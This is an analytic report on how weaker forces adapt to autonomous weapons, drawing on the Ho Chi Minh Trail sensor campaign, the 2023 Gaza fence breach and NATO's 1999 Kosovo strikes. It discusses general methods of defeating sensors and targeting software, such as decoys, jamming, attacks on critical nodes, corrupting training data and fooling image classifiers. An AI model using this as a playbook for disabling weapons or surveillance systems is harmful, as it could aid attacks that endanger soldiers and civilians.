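# How Weaker Adversaries Adapt to Autonomous Weapons

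## Autonomous weapons and the choices open to a weaker opponent

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The drone picks which radar to attack within an area that people choose. Newer weapons use trained software to look for targets. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible.

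When one side fields such weapons, the other side changes its equipment, tactics or behaviour to reduce their effect. Any such change is a countermeasure. Weaker adversaries, meaning states or armed groups with far fewer military resources than their opponent, have the most reason to look for countermeasures, because they can seldom match the other side machine for machine. (An armed group is an organised force, such as an insurgency or a militia, that fights but is not part of a state's military.)

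Public debate often groups autonomous weapons with remote-controlled weapons and decision-support systems. A remote-controlled weapon, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper drone, has no pilot on board, but a human operator orders every attack over a communications link. A decision-support system, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *AI and Irregular Warfare*, described how Maven let the US military analyse surveillance video on a very large scale, while human analysts still decided what the data meant and what to do about it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats decision support as a separate policy problem, with issues that the talks on autonomous weapons have left out or barely explored.

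### Where the line runs

The two most important official definitions of autonomous weapons differ slightly. The Pentagon's definition, in Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, including weapons that a supervisor could override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Classification depends on the operator's role in choosing targets, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists that supposed requirement among the myths about US policy.

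The other definition comes from Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report, with a revised characterization, on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the text should be read in terms of what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function.

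The Pentagon and Geneva approaches would seem to classify the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, differently. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself. In practice an operator must approve each attack, so the Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous, but it would seem to fall inside the Geneva characterization as the chair reads it. An opponent has good reason to prefer the Geneva approach, whatever its legal merits, because people under attack cannot see the other side's operating procedures, and those procedures can change overnight.

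Some other cases sit close to the line:

- The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, has terminal guidance, which steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. It can keep chasing a target after the link drops, but in earlier versions a human operator flew it until the final dive. A person chose the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon.
- The Turkish Kargu-2 may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without any data link to an operator, according to a UN report of 2021. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous there. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.
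- Land and sea mines are "extremely simple autonomous weapons" to Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*. The Pentagon's directive leaves them out, as the scope note in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue shows.

The definitions are harder to apply to groups of targets. Under both, a weapon sent against a specific tank formation that people have identified is not autonomous, but by the chair's explanation in Geneva, it is autonomous if it is sent against tanks in general and can choose which ones to attack. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm launched at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The Pentagon's text does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Troops under threat from the air commonly scatter, so the target's own behaviour may determine whether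 a weapon counts as autonomous.

### What the weapon depends on

Moyes (2020), in *Target profiles*, reduces the working of such a weapon to a short sequence. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions hold, all within a stretch of time and space in which no human steps in. Each step can fail, and a good deal more has to be in place before the sequence can start:

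- Sensors need something to detect. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that automatic target recognition, a technology from the 1970s, still got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The software has improved enormously since 2017. No camera sees through a hillside, though.
- Trained software needs examples that resemble the battlefield. Kallenborn gives the case of a weapon that recognises a tank on a sunny day and then meets one in snow, or half behind a building. The software also needs a willing supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.
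- Navigation tells the weapon where it is, and links carry its orders and any override. An autonomous weapon can do without a constant control link, which is much of its appeal. Russia's uncrewed Uran-9 combat vehicle performed poorly in Syria partly because its remote control had a much shorter range than expected.
- Computing and power limit what the weapon can do on board and for how long. A force that watches a whole region also needs large facilities to store and analyse the data.
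- Bases have to be within reach. The Reaper's range keeps its logistical bases relatively close to its targets, as an article in War on the Rocks observes.
- Crews launch, repair and supervise the machines and plan their missions. The United States is setting up an entire Autonomous Warfare Command, for which, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported, officials issued near-term deadlines two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.
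- Political support at home keeps the campaign going. Autonomy probably makes this easier for the stronger side, since fewer of its soldiers are at risk. Kallenborn worries that it could make wars easier to start for the same reason. Civilian deaths, money and retaliation remain as causes of opposition.

### Five responses

An opponent can work against each of these dependencies, and the ways of doing so come down to five.

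The weaker side can hide from a weapon's sensors in caves or tunnels, behind smoke or camouflage, or among civilians. It can also deceive the software while the sensors still work, usually with a decoy, an object or signal that passes for a real target. A newer method of deception is to corrupt the data the software learns from. Finally, the weaker side can disrupt the weapon, either by jamming the radio or satellite signals it uses for control or navigation, or by stopping the machine itself with nets, gunfire or directed energy.

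A weaker opponent can also copy autonomous weapons and field its own. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that civilian industry leads innovation in autonomy, so much of the technology is available to buyers whom no arms maker would supply. Egel and colleagues thought it nearly certain that armed groups would get AI-enabled weapons, sometimes as gifts from a great power. But groups that can get advanced weapons may not want them. In an account published by the Hoover Institution, someone who worked with ten insurgent groups in the 1980s reported that Americans urged cutting-edge technology on them and every group refused.

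Finally, instead of attacking the weapon itself, the weaker side can target the bases, crews, computing and public support behind it, or something unrelated that the stronger side values. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Such strikes are often a form of horizontal escalation, which means widening a conflict to new places, countries or kinds of target.

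Real campaigns mix the five, and smoke or a dummy tank can belong under more than one heading. More importantly, autonomy changes the relative value of these choices. Jamming the control link is an obvious move against a remote-controlled weapon. US policy once made the result fairly predictable, because the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive told designers that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets by itself after losing contact. If Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U accurately, cutting the link to a weapon like it gains little, though its navigation signals may still be worth jamming. Successful jamming of control links therefore gives the stronger side a motive to field more autonomy, which should push the weaker side towards hiding, deceiving and striking elsewhere.

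### Whom autonomy favours

Three American writers on military technology, T. X. Hammes, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps, expect autonomy to help the weaker side. Durland (2024), in the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?*, summarises their reasons and then disputes the conclusion. Cheap machines put destructive power within reach of poor actors. Swarms may overwhelm better-equipped forces through numbers. Insurgents' weapons can also identify targets more easily, because a government's tanks, buildings and officials stand out from their surroundings more than insurgents do. An armed group may accept errors that a democracy would not.

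Durland accepts that these arguments have some merit but finds that they leave things out, most importantly surveillance. A machine too unreliable to be trusted with killing may still be good enough to watch a road, because a false alarm there does little harm. Cheap autonomous aircraft could search wide areas for smuggled weapons, ambushes and hidden bombs. Governments stand to gain more from this than insurgents do, because insurgents rely on staying hidden, while government buildings are already in plain view. The arguments also leave out the difficulty of supply. An armed group may be able to buy or build some drones, but Durland found no good evidence that one could make thousands a day, with components that resist countermeasures, without exposing its workshops. Software that performs well in combat may also need training data that nobody publishes.

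The richer side's advantage also depends on how the benefit of drones grows with their number. It keeps its lead if ten times as many drones bring ten times the benefit, but if each additional drone soon adds little, as with nuclear warheads, the weaker side can get much of the benefit from a small stock. Durland doubts that drones are like warheads in this respect but does not claim to know how their benefit scales.

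The last objection concerns countermeasures, and Durland's example is the torpedo boat, which was small, fast and comparatively cheap. In the late nineteenth century the Jeune École, a French school of naval thought, argued that torpedo boats would make the large ships of a power like Britain too vulnerable to survive. The large navies answered with torpedo nets, bulges along the hull and quick-firing guns. They also built the destroyer, a new type of ship that used small size and speed against the torpedo boats. Submarines later posed a similar threat by stealth, but Allied surface fleets remained viable through the Second World War.

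The case is strong evidence against any forecast that considers only the first move and ignores the response. It is weaker evidence that autonomy will favour the strong. Britain and its peers kept their position by paying for nets, guns and a new class of warship, the destroyer. They could afford to, but a weapon that forces such spending on a richer opponent has still achieved something. The destroyer also shows that either side can copy the other. Kallenborn argues that a defender can more easily shape the surroundings so that an attacker's machines misread them, and that defensive weapons are likely to be cheaper because they need not move. Both points favour the weak, at least when they fight on their own ground.

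Durland declines to make a forecast and accepts that roadside bombs and the AK-47 rifle fit the rule that cheap weapons help poor fighters. That caution seems right for the question as usually put, but the arguments divide fairly well by task. Autonomy seems more likely to help the weak when they attack large, exposed and easily recognised targets, such as an airfield or a column of tanks, and more likely to help the strong when they search wide areas for people and objects that are small and hidden. Which effect is larger would then depend on the kind of war.

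### What past cases can support

Few weaker adversaries have yet faced offensive autonomous weapons, so any forecast must draw on older technology. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most weapons able to find and engage targets by themselves were defensive, worked under human supervision, and fired on their own only when people could not react in time. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type.

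Past cases are a good guide when the weaker side exploited a dependency that the new weapon shares with the old system. A tunnel, for example, defeats a camera whether a person or a program examines the image. Past cases are a much poorer guide when the weaker side exploited the operator, who might have been tired, hesitant, or reachable only over a radio link. Most earlier systems had a human operator somewhere in the chain, so it helps to identify which part of the system failed in each case.

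The record is also skewed towards tricks that worked. People retell the story of a poor army fooling an expensive sensor with a cheap trick, while fighters whose trick failed often left no account. Durland suggests counting how often new military technologies have favoured one side or the other, which would be better evidence than a few favourite stories. Many reports about autonomous weapons also come from interested parties. Ukraine's intelligence service described the V2U, a manufacturer disputes what happened in Libya, and contractors, as Just Security remarks, describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

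The pace of adaptation is probably the hardest thing to infer from experience with human crews. Armies retrain gunners and analysts one at a time, whereas a software update can reach every weapon of a type at once. A decoy that might have worked for months against human crews could therefore stop working within days of its discovery. Until the update arrives, though, the decoy may fool every weapon of that type. Updates also require fresh battlefield data and time for testing. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but an army losing equipment every day may well not wait for the review.

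## Two sensor barriers: the Ho Chi Minh Trail and the Gaza fence

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a web of roads and footpaths through southern Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam. From December 1967 until 1972 the United States tried to stop the traffic with Igloo White, a system of air-dropped sensors, a computer centre in Thailand, and aircraft. The aircraft flew to positions calculated by the computers and sometimes bombed without anyone on board seeing a truck. Igloo White was not an autonomous weapon, because officers ordered every attack, but it depended on many of the same things as one, and the North Vietnamese had four years to work against them.

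By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam, and a group of civilian university scientists called the Jasons proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts. Senior commanders disliked the idea. General William Westmoreland, who led US forces in Vietnam, thought that no fence would be foolproof "without men to cover it by fire". The barrier could have few such men in Laos, because the country was neutral and the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops there, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* explains.

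### From sensor signal to strike

The most automated version of the process was a technique called Commando Bolt. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign, describes it in enough detail to follow step by step:

1. Aircraft dropped strings of sensors along a known road. Some sensors hung in the trees and picked up sound, while others buried themselves in the soil and registered vibration. One array had up to four strings of three to six sensors, about 200 metres apart.
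2. A passing convoy set off the sensors one after another. An aircraft circling overhead relayed their weak signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, in Thailand.
3. At the centre, computers matched the signals with the sensors' recorded positions. An intelligence officer at a screen read the convoy's speed, size and direction from the pattern.
4. The computer calculated when the trucks would pass one of several points on the road that planners had chosen in advance.
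5. A second officer, usually an experienced fighter pilot, radioed the point and the time to a waiting aircraft. The crew entered them into a small onboard computer, which gave the course, height and speed at which to release the bombs. The crew steered by loran, a radio navigation system.

Navy and Marine crews could also pick up the convoy on radar, but Air Force crews relied on the coordinates alone. Because the sensors could not locate each truck exactly, the Air Force scattered small bomblets over a whole zone. The bomblets' fragments were too light to do much damage except to radiators, tyres and fuel tanks.

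Only a minority of attacks on the trail worked this way. More often, the centre passed warnings to airborne controllers, who directed patrol pilots and gunships. The most effective gunship, the AC-130, mostly found its own targets. The warnings could be slow. In a test in May 1970, the airborne controllers heard about a convoy an average of 13 minutes after its last truck had left the sensor string. An autonomous weapon circling nearby could remove most of that delay.

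The sensors worked fairly well once the early faults were fixed. According to an Air Force report, *Igloo White, July 1968* (Caine, 1970), 40 to 60 percent of the data was at first lost between sensor and computer, but by early 1969 the loss was down to about 17 percent. Caine also cited a study in which the sensors' truck counts came close to what pilots saw. However, the sensors could only count trucks on roads where someone had thought to drop them.

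### Countermeasures, documented and legendary

The North Vietnamese kept changing the roads. By Nalty's account, an estimated 19,450 North Vietnamese and allied Laotian engineers and labourers repaired bomb damage, cut bypasses, and hung vines and fresh branches on trellises over the route. Even at the peak of the bombing, they built a mile or two of new road a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A convoy on a new bypass set off no sensors, so from late 1970 the Americans laid sensors in bands across whole valleys where they expected the next bypass. The bands helped, but the North Vietnamese kept building. By January 1973, trucks could drive the length of the trail under cover, coming into the open only to cross streams.

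The road crews also used decoys to fool the aircraft. They built entire fake truck parks out of wood and canvas, visible from the air but not obvious enough to arouse suspicion. They left cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, so that gunfire started a blaze that blinded infrared sensors and looked like a newly destroyed truck. Dummy gun positions drew aircraft into range of real guns hidden nearby.

The number of anti-aircraft guns in southern Laos rose from an estimated 166 at the end of November 1968 to 621 five months later. Igloo White was only part of the reason. President Lyndon Johnson had just stopped the bombing of North Vietnam, which let American aircraft fly hundreds more sorties a day against the trail and freed the guns that had defended the North. The guns also made planting sensors more dangerous, because aircraft had to fly low, straight and level to drop them. In February 1971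 the Air Force suspended sensor drops near two mountain passes and the junction town of Tchepone, some of the places where it most needed sensors.

Some countermeasures exploited American air force habits that had little to do with sensors. Convoys ran in the late afternoon, between the last day patrols and the first night patrols, a gap that existed partly because ground crews changed shifts then. North Vietnamese gunners also listened to American radio traffic and learned the code words. When the Americans introduced scrambled radio in January 1970, the danger to Commando Bolt flights fell so abruptly that the Navy and Marines soon stopped sending escorts.

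There is less evidence that the North Vietnamese fed the sensors false signals. A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said that his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. Soldiers who knew roughly where a sensor had landed could look for it, then destroy it, avoid it or feed it false signals. Nalty suggests only that they may have played recordings of truck noise to sensors. They certainly removed some sensors. The Air Force played a Senate committee a tape on which a tree falls on a work crew that had chopped it down to reach a sensor caught in its branches.

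The best-known stories have the weakest support. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeats, without giving a source, that the North Vietnamese hung buckets of urine in the trees and drove animals up the trail. The urine story has some basis, since the Americans had a chemical "people sniffer" that reacted to sweat and urine, but most sensors on the trail responded to sound or vibration, and a bucket of urine would not have affected them. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website about the route, recounts claims it calls unverified that soldiers moved the sensors around and that trucks circled them to imitate a large convoy.

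The North Vietnamese seem never to have tried jamming the radio link between the sensors and the aircraft overhead. American engineers had known since 1966 that an enemy could do this, and they accepted the risk. The North Vietnamese may have lacked the equipment, or they may have seen that jamming would show the Americans where to look, whereas abandoning a monitored road would not.

### Counting trucks

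The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, and laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million. Running the system cost about $200 million a year. The Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons, when the roads were passable and traffic was heaviest.

Few outsiders believed the Air Force's count of trucks hit. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency came to discount pilots' claims by 75 percent. Senate staff pointed out in 1971 that the latest annual total was larger than the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The equipment and modifications alone cost about $46,000 per truck on the Air Force's own count, and about $185,000 on the discounted count. The cost-exchange ratio (what one side spends divided by what it costs the other) was even worse for the United States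 than these figures suggest, because the Soviet Union, China and other allies supplied the trucks, and North Vietnam's own losses were mainly labour and lives.

To check its crews' claims, the Air Force sent reconnaissance aircraft at first light during the 1969–70 dry season to photograph the places where crews had reported hitting trucks. In six weeks the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 claims. The Air Force accepted innocent explanations, such as wrong coordinates, bad weather, and road crews who dragged the wrecks into the jungle before dawn, and left its totals unchanged. Videotapes from the gunships later confirmed at most half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck.

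The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, defended the claims. He found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed, and argued that the claims were at least not absurd. The match looks loose in Nalty's figures. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970, while the Air Force claimed 10,000 destroyed or damaged in the 1969–70 season alone. Mechanics presumably repaired some of the damaged trucks, which narrows the gap. North Vietnam's orders rose sharply in 1971, but it was preparing an invasion and would have wanted more trucks regardless of its losses.

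Estimates of the supplies that got through varied even more, although the people making them had access to much the same information. For the 1970–71 season, the Seventh Air Force first reported that only 11.7 percent of the cargo entering Laos had got through. William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force earlier in the war, later put it at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said afterwards that air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics.

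The counting method explains some of the spread. In the first dry-season campaign, analysts counted every destroyed truck as 2.09 tons of lost supplies and every damaged one as 0.52 tons. They also assigned tonnages to fires and secondary explosions, so a can of fuel burning in an old wreck could be recorded as two tons of lost ammunition or rice. The North Vietnamese probably did not know the formula, but they controlled much of what analysts counted.

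The CIA wanted to ignore the counting and judge the campaign by what the enemy managed to do in South Vietnam. That is a better test, but the enemy controlled that result too. Momyer took the quiet spring of 1971 as proof that the bombing had starved the North Vietnamese of supplies. A Pentagon review group saw that the North Vietnamese might equally have had enough supplies and been waiting for the Americans to leave. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks that had come down the trail undetected. The sensors had registered a large fall in traffic after January, but this could have meant that there was less traffic, that the deliveries were complete, or that the trucks were using other roads.

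C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, explained the failure to General Lucius Clay that May. The Air Force had wrongly assumed that the sensors covered the whole road network, when they covered only the roads it knew about, though the devices themselves had not broken down. Better sensors would have made the count on those roads more precise and might well have made the Air Force more confident in it. There was also a political reason to believe good news, because the Nixon administration was withdrawing troops and needed the bombing to protect the withdrawal.

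An autonomous weapon that assesses its own strikes would have a worse version of this problem. If its sensor misidentified a wreck as a truck, the same sensor would record the resulting fire as a successful strike, and there would be no pilot to question the result.

### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

In 2021, Israel finished a new barrier of about 65 kilometres around the Gaza Strip, after three years of work and 3.5 billion shekels. The Algemeiner's *Hamas Massacre and Gaza War Shows Technological Superiority Can’t Bring Peace* (2023) lists an underground wall with sensors against tunnels, cameras meant to cover the whole area, remote-controlled weapons linked to the detection system, and control rooms. Three days after the Hamas attack, AFP's *Snipers, drones, bulldozers* (2023) reported that Israel had long thought the barrier impenetrable.

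Human observers operated the guns remotely, through a system whose Hebrew name means "See-Shoot", according to Ynetnews' *Step-by-step*. Because the guns were not autonomous, the attack is evidence about autonomous weapons only where such weapons would have had the same weakness.

Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, had studied the barrier at length. Israel Hayom's *The road to Oct 7* (2024) reported that Hamas had access to dozens of cameras in and around Israeli border communities. Most were civilian and private, and some overlooked the fence and security facilities. Hamas also hacked soldiers' phones and flew drones on the Gaza side to photograph Israeli territory at an angle. According to Israel Hayom's *Jaw dropping findings* (2024), the Israeli army had noticed both activities but learned the extent of the hacking only when it seized Hamas's servers during the war.

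The attack began at dawn under a barrage of rockets, which the Middle East Institute put at about 3,000 in 20 minutes. Soldiers took shelter, leaving fewer of them to watch the border. Small drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the gun turrets. The New York Times' *How Hamas Attacked Israel's Communications Towers* counted at least four towers under attack. Hamas said that 35 drones took part in the first strike. According to the German broadcaster DW, they included adapted commercial quadcopters from the Chinese makers DJI and Autel. Snipers shot at cameras and at the guns' exposed ammunition boxes, and jamming kept the army's southern Gaza headquarters from alerting other units. According to an AFP report carried by Prothom Alo, bulldozers then tore through the six-metre-tall fence, and more than 1,500 fighters crossed in pick-up trucks and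 on motorcycles.

Within days, four senior Israeli security officials gave The New York Times their initial assessments, which The Australian Jewish News' *Gaza fence limitations* summarises. In their view, the main failure was the army's over-reliance on a remotely controlled fence with poor protection against drones and snipers. Few soldiers stood near the border, partly because the army had moved forces to the West Bank and partly because it trusted the fence. Intelligence officers had sent an urgent alert that morning about a surge of activity on Hamas's networks, but the border guards did not act on it, presumably because they never received or read it. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* also faults the reliance on remote-controlled systems, and adds that Hamas's messaging had fooled the army about the group's intentions.

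These are early judgments, and officials who blame the fence may be protecting the people who decided how many soldiers to put behind it. But the physical sequence of events is well documented, partly by Hamas's own footage. Westmoreland's complaint about fences without men behind them would have applied to the Gaza fence almost word for word.

### Would autonomous guns have held?

Autonomy would have made little difference against the drones and snipers. A charge dropped on a turret or a bullet through its camera disables the gun whether an observer or a program aims it. Autonomy could have helped more against the jamming and the attacks on the towers. A remote-controlled gun is useless once it loses its link, even if it is undamaged, whereas a gun with its own camera, computer and battery could have kept firing. It also would not have needed an observer at a screen while rockets were landing.

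Some guns might therefore have stayed in action. How much that would have helped depends on how many turrets Hamas cut off but did not destroy, which is unclear from the early accounts. Even a working gun would eventually have run out of ammunition, with attackers crossing in several places at once.

Much also depends on what the gun is programmed to do when it loses contact with its supervisors. Under a rule like the Pentagon's of 2012, which allows no new targets after a loss of contact, the guns would have stopped firing at the same moment as the real ones. A gun that kept shooting would have had to distinguish the attackers from the Israeli soldiers and residents who were in the same area within minutes of the breach, with nobody able to correct it. On ordinary days, a gun that fires by itself at people near a fence would eventually kill a farmer or a child. The army might well then switch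 it to manual control, which Hamas would have had a motive to bring about.

Israel kept few soldiers near the border partly because it trusted guns that needed an operator, and it would probably have trusted autonomous guns even more. This is the most serious reason to doubt that autonomous guns would have changed the outcome. The alert that nobody acted on would have gone unread either way. Autonomous guns might have slowed the attack in places, but they seem unlikely to have stopped it, and Hamas would have had years to learn about them and could have assigned more drones to the turrets.

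### Slow erosion and sudden disruption

The North Vietnamese took years to wear down Igloo White, while Hamas disabled the Gaza fence in a morning. Much of the difference is that Hamas could reach the critical parts of the system it faced. Igloo White's most critical points were its computer centre, which was in Thailand, and its relay aircraft, which kept well clear of known missile sites. The North Vietnamese could reach the sensors, roads and low-flying aircraft, but there were thousands of these, so they had to work on them a little at a time. At Gaza, the generators, cameras and turrets were within range of a quadcopter or a rifle. As cheap drones fly further, weaker adversaries will more often be able to attack a system's critical points directly, as Hamas did.

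The two approaches also required different resources. Erosion took thousands of labourers, hundreds of guns and control of the ground, while disruption took a few dozen drones, some snipers, and years of reconnaissance and secrecy. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes the drones as relatively cheap and homemade, and finds little new in Hamas owning them. Hamas's innovation was to use them against the few parts that the rest of the fence depended on.

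The stronger side also learns less from deception than from sudden disruption. In Laos, the system kept producing encouraging numbers, so the Air Force twice upgraded its sensors without finding out how much it was missing. The Israeli army had a similar problem before the Gaza attack, because the border looked quiet whether the fence was deterring Hamas or Hamas was preparing. The army seems to have interpreted the quiet much as Momyer interpreted the spring of 1971. But once the attack began, the failure was obvious within hours. An army that has seen such a failure can put a roof over the turrets, back up the power supply and station more soldiers nearby, so the same plan is unlikely to work again. A weaker adversary therefore has reason to save sudden disruption for an attack it thinks is worth losing the method for, while it can keep building dummy truck parks every night for years.

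## Serbian decoys in 1999 and the deception of machine vision

For 78 days in the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end the violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Some of the bombing targeted the Yugoslav army and police inside Kosovo, who had about 300 tanks there but no hope of winning in the air. They hid, kept moving and built decoys, much as the North Vietnamese had in Laos, and they withdrew with most of their tanks when the war ended.

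Serbia's air defences survived because missile crews kept moving and switched their radars on only selectively, according to RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002). A radar gives away its position when it transmits. NATO lost only two aircraft to the air defences but never fully neutralised them. Guns and shoulder-fired missiles also kept NATO's pilots above 10,000 feet, where one of them, Phil Haun, searched for tanks through binoculars, as he recalls in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019).

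The army scattered under trees and in villages. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time. When vehicles did come into view, information often passed so slowly from sensor to controller to pilot that the vehicles could move before the bombs arrived. Soldiers also took civilian cars, which NATO's rules barred it from attacking, and drove them from village to village to expel the inhabitants.

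Decoys multiplied as the war went on. The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* described some of them soon after the bombing stopped. Haun found dummies hard to tell from real vehicles at that height, and pilots generally bombed both. A target that disappeared when bombed had probably been a dummy. Haun defends bombing both as sensible when bombs are plentiful and targets rare.

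### Counting tanks

The Pentagon published its figures for vehicles and guns hit in Kosovo on 10 June 1999, as the bombing ended. In September, after a ground survey, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, gave lower figures. Newsweek published far lower figures in May 2000, using data from a team that had inspected the strike sites. *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign, compares the three sets of figures, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* gives the Serb claims.

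| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serb claims | 13 | 6 | 27 |

NATO's survey covered 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, the surveyors accepted 93 as hits, 26 from wrecks they confirmed on site and 67 on other evidence. Of the rest, 60 were impossible to confirm, 19 were duplicates and 9 had hit decoys. To accept a hit, the surveyors wanted two sources, such as a pilot's report and cockpit video, showing that a weapon had landed on what appeared to be a valid target. A bomb that only broke a tank's track could therefore count, and so presumably could one that hit a convincing decoy.

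Most of the dispute is about the 67 vehicles that left no wreck. General John Corley, who led the survey, said the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged equipment. The inspection team whose data Newsweek used found no drag marks, and *Disjointed War* says the army probably would not have risked its few heavy transporters to recover scrap. Haun thinks removal was normal. In 2010 he returned to six of his strike sites, and at one of them villagers confirmed that his missile had destroyed a self-propelled gun. They said either the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away other damaged vehicles. Pilots also reported that equipment they had struck one day was gone the next, but the crew of an undamaged tank would also have driven it away.

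Under a 1996 regional arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared its holdings every year, which gives a rough check on how many tanks and self-propelled guns NATO destroyed. Between the 1999 and 2000 declarations, its tanks fell from 1,025 to 1,016 and its self-propelled guns by one. The government may have misreported, and repaired tanks stayed on the list, so the declarations can't show how many were damaged. But they make it unlikely that NATO destroyed many more than the 26 its surveyors found. The number damaged and later repaired is probably impossible to establish.

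Decoys seem to explain less of the army's survival than their fame suggests. The surveyors identified decoys in only 5 percent of the reported strikes on tanks. A light decoy leaves little behind, so some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes probably hit decoys too. Even if all 60 did, decoys would account for only 38 percent of the reported strikes. Trees, cloud and villages probably saved more tanks than decoys did.

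### What hiding cost

Clark argued that NATO had done enough by keeping the heavy equipment "in hiding, under wraps, ineffective". He was right that hiding made the equipment less effective. Missile crews that kept their radars off survived, but they could do little to stop the bombing. Tanks scattered among barns and woods cannot easily fight another army.

However, NATO sent no army into Kosovo during the bombing, and Yugoslav forces needed only rifles and stolen cars to expel civilians. The number of Yugoslav ground troops in the province more than tripled during the campaign. When the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian armed group, attacked near Mount Pastrik with NATO air support, Yugoslav counterattacks drove it back nearly to where it had started. Inspectors later found no destroyed equipment there.

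Haun considers the count of destroyed tanks a poor measure, because a low count can mean either that the bombing failed or that it frightened the crews into hiding. Like the CIA in Vietnam, he prefers to judge bombing by what the enemy can still do, and by that measure the strikes on forces in Kosovo failed. Milosevic still gave in, and historians disagree about how much to credit the bombing of Serbia's economy, Russian pressure and the threat of invasion. But the army's skill at hiding did not protect the bridges, factories and power stations that NATO was also bombing.

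### How people and software go wrong

One of Haun's own mistakes involved no decoy. On 12 May 1999 he saw a long metal building near the village of Viti. Intelligence had reported tanks in the village, and muddy tracks led from empty earth berms to the building. The clues were genuine, and the tanks had been inside until the day before. By the time Haun and two Turkish jets bombed the building, it held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. The owners, who were in the adjoining house, escaped unhurt. Haun believed for 11 years that the strike had been a success. Software that attacked only what it recognised on camera as a tank would not have bombed the building, even two days earlier when the tanks were inside.

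Image-recognition software makes a different kind of mistake. Training adjusts a classifier, a program that labels images, until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. The classifier ends up relying on whatever colours, textures and shapes separated the labels in those pictures. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that green paint and the letter Z would be obvious cues for Russian vehicles. The classifier gives each new image a score for every label, and an autonomous weapon would attack only if the score for a permitted target passed a threshold.

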